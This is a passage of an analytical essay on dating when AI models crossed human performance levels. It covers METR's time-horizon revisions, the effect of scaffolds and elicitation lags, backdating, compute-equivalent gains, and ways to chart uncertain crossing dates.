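| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models mostly went down and newer ones went up, so progress since 2023 looked faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. It would be easy to read the higher scores as newly discovered abilities, but METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance. For three models it published horizons that let us separate the effect of the tasks from that of the software:

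| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 116 | 119 |

Changing the tasks added 22 minutes to o3's horizon, and changing the software added 3 minutes. The horizon of GPT-4's March 2023 version fell by 35%. The new software can't have caused that fall, because METR ran the model on the new tasks with the old software, Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model.

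The software is the part of this update closest to elicitation because it includes the scaffold and its prompts. On the old tasks, changing the software had a larger effect, but the direction varied by model. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old tasks with Vivaria, which suggests that Vivaria's scaffold got slightly more out of them.

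METR's March 2026 correction involved no new runs. METR removed a penalty on steep curves from its calculation, which had made the fitted curves too shallow. Most of the tasks are short enough that strong models do well on them, and a curve that starts high and falls too gently reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

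Horizons near the limit of the task set are especially sensitive to this kind of choice. METR calculated that if Claude Opus 4.6 had done better and succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because the curve would have been steeper. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

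Small revisions like these can change the date of a crossing. Suppose the threshold is a one-hour horizon. On the old estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed it with 56 minutes, and o3 reached it in April 2025. On the January estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with 60 minutes, which moves the crossing to that model's release in February, even though nobody had found a better way to prompt it. The margin of error on the new estimate runs from 32 to 106 minutes, so the four-minute change that moved the date by two months is well within it.

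METR has also tested elicitation more directly by changing only the scaffold. In February 2026, it reran two models it had already measured, using the scaffolds their developers had optimised for them: Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex for GPT-5. Neither model's horizon differed significantly from METR's earlier result. When METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamplings of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code hardly changed its horizon.

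By contrast, changing two settings on ARC-AGI-3 tripled Sol's score. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, although OpenAI had trained the model to keep it. METR's standard scaffolds probably didn't limit the models as much, so the specialised scaffolds had less to fix.

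## How backdating changes the length and shape of a traversal curve

Re-testing an old model can change the date of one crossing, but the length of a traversal depends on how far both its low and high crossings move.

### The length of the traversal

Suppose an AI system demonstrably passed the low level at time t, and another passed the high level T years later. A historian re-tests older models and finds an elicitation lag of g_low years for the first crossing and g_high years for the second. The backdated crossings fall at t − g_low and t + T − g_high. Subtracting the first from the second gives

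backdated traversal time = T + g_low − g_high.

The starting date drops out, and only the difference between the lags matters. If the demonstrated traversal took four years, three possible histories look like this:

| Case | g_low | g_high | Backdated traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lags | 1 year | 1 year | 4 years |
| Longer lag at the low level | 1.5 years | 0.5 years | 5 years |
| Earlier models too small for the technique | 0 | 0.5 years | 3.5 years |

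If the lag is a year at both ends of the traversal, backdating moves both dates back a year and the length stays the same. Someone who only wants to know how fast AI moved through the human range can then ignore backdating.

In the second case, researchers took a year and a half to find the prompt behind the first crossing but only six months to find the one behind the second. The underlying models took five years to get from the first crossing to the second, but the demonstrated traversal took four because researchers also got quicker at finding out what the models could do.

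In the third case, the technique that unlocked the high crossing works only above a certain model size, and every model before the low crossing was too small for it to work. The low crossing therefore stays where it was, while the high one moves back by half a year.

The upper crossing gets most of the attention, but backdating it alone gives T − g_high, which is too short by g_low. In the second case, the historian would get 3.5 years instead of 5 and report that backdating shortens the traversal when it lengthens it. In the third case the result would still be correct because g_low is zero, but nobody can know that without checking the earlier models. The error matters more when the traversal is short. If a traversal took one year and both lags were six months, backdating only the upper crossing would give six months, when the correct length is still one year.

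The two lags also constrain each other. A model that scores above the high level also scores above the low one, so the high crossing can't come first. Suppose the high crossing was demonstrated six months after the low one and has a lag of a year. The model that passed the high level then finished training six months before the low crossing was demonstrated, so the low crossing must have a lag of at least six months. A negative traversal time means that someone backdated the high crossing but not the low one.

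### Fewer and larger steps

A curve of the best score so far always rises in steps. On a curve of demonstrated performance, a step can come from a new model or from a better way of using an old one. On a fully backdated curve, steps come only when a model finishes training.

The invented model Birch-Instruct shows the effect. Suppose the best earlier score was 50, and that a later model, Cedar, finishes training in April 2023 and scores 90:

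| Date | Demonstrated curve | Backdated curve |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021, Birch-Instruct finishes training | 50 → 62 | 50 → 86 |
| June 2022, a researcher finds the new prompt | 62 → 86 | No change |
| April 2023, Cedar finishes training | 86 → 90 | 86 → 90 |

Both curves rise from 50 to 90, but backdating merges steps of 12 and 24 points into a single 36-point step, followed by eighteen months with no progress. A reader of the backdated curve might conclude that something extraordinary happened in October 2021.

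Part of that 36-point step may be an artefact of testing only one model with the new prompt. If the previous best model would have scored 70 with it, the step in October 2021 was from 70 to 86. Re-testing more of the old models would probably make the curve rise more evenly. Even then, each vertical step covers weeks or months of training, during which the model presumably improved gradually. Anyone with the intermediate checkpoints could test them and plot that improvement as a slope.

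Steps in the curve matter little on a chart that covers many models and years. METR plots each agent's time horizon at the model's release date, and its researcher Becker still found the trend surprisingly steady, according to a summary of his talk by AI Engineer (2025). Steps matter more when the traversal lasts only two years. If a new leading model arrives every six months, a backdated crossing can only fall on one of four or five dates, so the traversal time can easily be wrong by half a year.

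### Why the newest points are too low

Older models have had longer to benefit from new techniques. To see what this does to a curve, suppose that a laboratory releases one model a year and each scores 10 points more than the last on its release day. Suppose also that new techniques add 10 points to every model in its first year, another 10 in its second, and nothing after that:

| | Released 3 years ago | 2 years ago | 1 year ago | Today |
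|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on release | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Gain from techniques found since | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Best score known today | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Best score people will eventually find | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

The third row shows no progress for two years, even though the models improve at the same rate throughout. If the human range runs from 45 to 65, models crossed it in two years, because the model released a year ago can score 70. But nobody has seen a score above 60 yet, so a historian writing today would say that AI entered the human range three years ago and still hasn't reached the top of it.

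Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they plot deaths by the day they occurred. Reports take days or weeks to arrive, so the most recent days look better than they were. Epidemiologists usually correct for this using past delays. If hospitals normally report 60% of deaths within a week, 60 reported deaths for a day one week ago suggest a final count of about 100.

Two obstacles make it hard to correct AI curves in the same way. No one knows the normal pattern of delays, and it probably changes as developers learn to use their models better. Also, hospitals eventually report nearly every death, whereas an old model's score rises only if someone retests it. Researchers mostly try new techniques on new models, and they can't test a model that its developer has withdrawn, so some older points may stay too low permanently.

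Some of the delay comes from a shortage of testers. METR warns that it may not have a measurement for some time after a model's release and may skip some models. First tests may also use too small a token budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular report in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need to let recent models use many tokens to see what they can do in computer security. A low score from the first week may therefore mean only that the tester stopped the model early.

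An audit of 4,766 papers evaluating language models gives a rough idea of how far behind the published record can be. The median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many tests (cited in Starace, 2026, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*). According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The median paper was therefore about nine months behind at the faster rate, or nearly two years at the slower one. Some of this gap presumably exists because researchers tested older or cheaper models, and better prompts wouldn't close that part.

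### Turning a better technique into years

When nobody can re-test the old models, a historian might estimate how much a technique would have helped them. Scores on different tests aren't comparable, so the estimate needs a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a technique applied after training.

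To measure a technique's gain, a researcher trains a model with compute C and records its score with the technique, then finds the compute C′ that a similar model would need to get the same score without it. The gain is C′/C. For example, PaLM 62B with chain-of-thought prompting scored higher on GSM8K than PaLM 540B with an ordinary prompt. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least about 9.

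Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from techniques such as prompting, tool use, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Most gains were above 5 and some were above 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a headline range of 5 to 20 and a typical range of 5 to 30.

If training compute grows by a factor r each year, a gain of G is worth

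log G / log r years.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals 1.0 year of compute growth and a gain of 20 equals 1.9 years. This range doesn't change much within Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, which is fourfold to sixfold. It is 1.2 to 2.2 years at fourfold growth and 0.9 to 1.7 years at sixfold.

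These figures measure how long the field would have had to wait for larger training runs to produce the same score without the technique. They are easy to confuse with elicitation lags, but the two can differ. If a researcher finds a prompt with a gain of 25 on the day a model finishes training, the elicitation lag is zero, but the prompt is still equivalent to two years of compute growth.

The figures can be used to compare a curve drawn with a technique to one drawn without it. Suppose the traversal takes four years without the technique. If the technique has the same gain at every model size, both crossings move earlier by the same amount and the traversal still takes four years. If the gain is 5 at the low human level and 20 at the high one, the low crossing moves earlier by 1.0 year and the high one by 1.9, so the traversal takes 4 + 1.0 − 1.9 = 3.1 years. Whether the gain varies with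 model size therefore matters a lot for the length of the traversal.

### Problems with measuring gains in compute

The gains from prompting depend on scale. Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K, so the gain at that size was below 1, but at 62 billion parameters it was at least 9. A single figure therefore can't describe both ends of a traversal from small models to large ones.

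Davidson and colleagues recognise this and avoid applying their estimates to larger models. They also note that the gain can be defined in two ways, which give the same result only if the gain is the same at every scale. One is the extra compute an ordinary model would need to match the enhanced one. The other is the compute a developer could save by using the technique and keeping the score fixed. Dating a crossing at a fixed human level requires the second definition.

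Research on training methods has found the same kind of dependence. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. In a newsletter article on software progress, Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOPs of training compute and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. At fivefold growth per year, that gain equals 1.1 years of growth at the smaller scale and 2.0 years at the larger. The paper also estimates gains of tens of thousands of times for far larger models, but those estimates deserve much less trust because they are extrapolated from experiments that stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

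The usual models of progress leave this out. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main analysis that better methods shift the line relating compute to capability without changing its slope, and discusses what would happen if the slope changed too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms improve AI only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, a new technique might do nothing for an old, small model, however much it helps a new one.

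The estimates also vary enormously between tests. These are some of the gains in Davidson and colleagues' paper, converted at fivefold growth:

| Technique | Test | Gain | Years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools | Translation | 1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning and majority voting | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6 | 1.1 |
| Agent that searches over possible solutions | Programming (HumanEval) | More than 10 | More than 1.4 |
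| Solved examples in the prompt | Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | More than 26 | More than 2.0 |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | School mathematics (GSM8K) | More than 26 | More than 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning and majority voting | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 1,200,000 | 8.7 |

The estimate that fine-tuning and voting brought competition mathematics forward by almost nine years is not credible. Davidson and colleagues themselves call some of these estimates implausibly high. The figure comes from assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. A huge gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on a particular test, rather than that the technique helps a lot. The measure is meaningless for tasks that a model can't attempt without a scaffold, such as running an experiment in a chemistry laboratory, because there is no score without the scaffold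 to compare with.

Even the less extreme estimates may be too high. Davidson and colleagues took all their results from other papers, whose authors had an incentive to choose tests that made their technique look good. PaLM 540B was also trained on too little text for its size, which made it easier for PaLM 62B to beat. When Davidson and colleagues used results from more recent models, they found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting.

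Multiplying gains together would make the problem worse. Chain-of-thought prompting, with a gain of 9, and answer selection, with a gain of 26, would have a combined gain of 234, or 3.4 years. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the true combined gain is much lower, because the techniques partly fix the same weaknesses, but they had too little data to check.

A separate weakness of the conversion to years is that it counts only growth in compute, though developers also find better training methods and data. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, a tenfold cut is equivalent to compute growing fiftyfold a year. At that rate, a gain of 5 is worth about five months, and a gain of 20 about nine.

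The shorter range better estimates how long the field would have waited, because developers would have kept improving their software in the meantime. But it is very uncertain, and the tenfold figure probably includes some of the techniques whose value we are trying to measure. The range of 1.0 to 1.9 years is best treated as the value of a typical technique if only compute had improved, and it is too rough to date any particular crossing.

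### Have lags become shorter since GPT-4?

If elicitation lags have shrunk since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the lag at the low end of the human range (g_low) is larger than the lag at the high end (g_high) for many recent traversals. AI would then have moved through the human range more slowly than the demonstrated dates suggest.

For chain-of-thought prompting, the answer is almost certainly yes. Developers now train models to write out their reasoning, so users no longer have to discover that it helps. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) finds that an instruction to think step by step adds very little for models already optimised for reasoning. Worked examples from the test's own dataset significantly lower these models' scores, probably because imitating the examples' style and format interferes with solving the problem.

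Programming scaffolds show a similar trend. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares results on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing faults in real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, a spread of 20 points. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the spread was 4.4 points, from 73.2% to 77.6%.

That comparison makes the change look bigger than it was, because a model that already solves three quarters of the problems has fewer left to gain. The best scaffold removed 30% of the older model's failures and 16% of the newer models'. Some of that 16% may be due to the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, in which case the scaffold contributed even less.

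AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked SWE-bench scores over time with a simple scaffold and with the best one available. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Until then, a new model with a simple scaffold hadn't matched the previous generation's model with its best scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds matter less now, the test has become too easy, or people haven't had time to build good scaffolds for the newest models. If the last explanation is right, the narrowing is an example of the recency bias.

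METR's re-tests with Claude Code and Codex suggest that scaffolds matter less on programming tasks, since neither product beat METR's own scaffolds even though both had existed for some time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) adds that earlier tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max found no major improvement either. Its author thinks that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might do much better there than GPT-5 does, but doubts that its time horizon would be more than twice as long. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, so even a doubling would equal only about four months of progress.

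Starace's controlled experiment suggests the opposite. He tested five models on GAIA, a test of general tasks such as searching the web and reading files, using three scaffolds for each model. Contrary to his prediction, the more capable models did not depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, by 28 points, more than for either of Anthropic's smaller models.

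The 28-point gap excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different web tools from the other two. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode switched off, so scaffolds that make a model plan may have been replacing planning it would normally do itself. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Still, the study is good evidence that a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to get the best performance from.

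These studies all measure gaps in scores, and a large gap can have a short lag if someone closes it quickly. The dated examples do suggest that lags have become shorter. The lag was at most eleven months for text-davinci-002 on arithmetic in 2022 and at most about half a year for the sports test, whereas Land submitted his ARC-AGI-2 system four days after GPT-5.2 came out. But these are only a few cases, and it is too early for anyone to have observed a two-year lag for a model released in December 2025. A better prompt found in 2028 would add a longer lag to these examples.

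Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how the gains from techniques applied after training grow over time, but concluded that the data were insufficient. At most, the evidence suggests that lags have probably shrunk for reasoning and programming, where developers put most of their effort. There is little reason to assume the same for unfamiliar tasks such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, where changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score as recently as July 2026.

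### Ways to plot an uncertain date

A historian can draw a crossing as a horizontal bar rather than a point, from the earliest defensible date to the date of the demonstration. Suppose that in the four-year traversal, the low crossing has a lag of up to 1.5 years and the high crossing has a lag of up to 0.5. The shortest possible traversal runs from the end of the first bar to the start of the second, which is 3.5 years. The longest runs from the start of the first bar to the end of the second, which is 5.5 years. Bars are the most honest option when nobody can re-test the old models, but the left end of each bar depends on how loosely the historian defines "the same capability", so each bar needs a note identifying the checkpoint it starts from.

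The lags can also be plotted on their own chart. *How far behind are open models* does this for a different delay, the time between a closed model first reaching some score and an open one matching it. Each point is placed at the later date, and its height is the length of the delay. Plotting each elicitation lag at the date of its demonstration keeps later discoveries from adding new crossings to past years, though re-tests of old models could still lengthen the lags already on the chart. But a short lag demonstrated today doesn't show what people have yet to discover in today's models.

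Another option is to score each model by the best result anyone achieves within a year of its release. In the invented series, the first three models then score 40, 50 and 60, the fourth has no score yet, and the false plateau disappears. This is a simple way to remove the recency bias, but the chart is always a year out of date and leaves out any prompt discovered after the first year. Models also still receive different amounts of effort, since thousands of people may spend that year trying to improve a popular model while hardly anyone touches an obscure one.

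Giving every model the same techniques also accounts for effort, and it is the best way to measure how much the models themselves improved, provided the old ones are still available. But no single technique is fair to all of them. Worked examples greatly helped PaLM 540B but harm some recent reasoning models, so a chart that used them throughout would understate recent progress. In Starace's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on the harder questions when it planned before acting, while only Anthropic's models did better with a scaffold of several cooperating roles than with the simplest scaffold.

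A better rule is to use the same *list* of techniques for every model and count each model's best result. The tester should choose the best technique for each model on separate practice questions, because picking the highest of many scores on the real test rewards luck. When the tester adds a new technique to the list, they have to run it on the old models as well as the new ones.

Finally, a chart can have two curves, one for demonstrated performance and one for latent capability. The first shows what people could do with AI at the time, so it doesn't change when a new prompt appears. The second plots each model's best known score at the date its training ended. The horizontal distance between the curves at any human level is the elicitation lag for that level. AISI's SWE-bench chart also has two curves, but they compare simple and elaborate scaffolds available at the same time, and neither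 includes later discoveries.

Two curves are best for a general history because they show both the order of events and the effect of backdating. The latent curve should be labelled with the date of its last revision, and its most recent year or two should be drawn in a lighter colour to warn readers that those scores will probably rise. Where the old models no longer exist, the historian can use bars instead.

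### Comparisons with chess and ImageNet

AI Impacts uses the dates of demonstrations, and by those dates AI took about 49 years to cross the human range in chess and about three in ImageNet. Comparing these figures with backdated ones for language models may not be fair.

The conclusion that language models were much faster than chess programs holds with or without backdating. Suppose a language model traversal took two years by demonstrated dates, and backdating changes it to one year or three. All of these are far shorter than the 49 years for chess. Backdating has a larger effect on estimates of how many times faster language models were, because the ratio is about 25 for two years, 49 for one and 16 for three. It could also change their order relative to ImageNet, which took three years. A two-year traversal is faster than that, but if backdating lengthens it to three years, the two are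 tied.

The obvious remedy is to backdate the older cases by the same rule. This would change very little for many of them, because finished programs like Deep Blue, which was built to play chess, rarely had abilities that nobody had noticed.

A finished chess program usually still plays better, though, if it has more time per move or a faster computer, because it can examine more positions. This is like letting a language model write more tokens or try more answers, and unlike running a modern program on an old computer, it adds no new knowledge of chess. A historian who credits a 2022 language model with what it can do using a hundred times the usual computation per question should allow a 1980s chess program the same increase per move. That might well make the chess crossing several years earlier. Image classifiers would also be backdated somewhat, because averaging a network's answers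 over several croppings of the same photograph tends to make it more accurate.

A fair comparison therefore needs the same limit on computation for every system. The simplest limit is what a competitor could normally use at the time, such as tournament time controls on an available computer, or a few hundred tokens on an ordinary online service. Under that limit, a one-sentence prompt still counts in the language model's favour, and the chess and ImageNet dates probably stay close to where AI Impacts put them. If a historian can't apply one limit to all three, it is better to compare demonstrated dates for all of them and use the backdated curve only to compare language models with one another.
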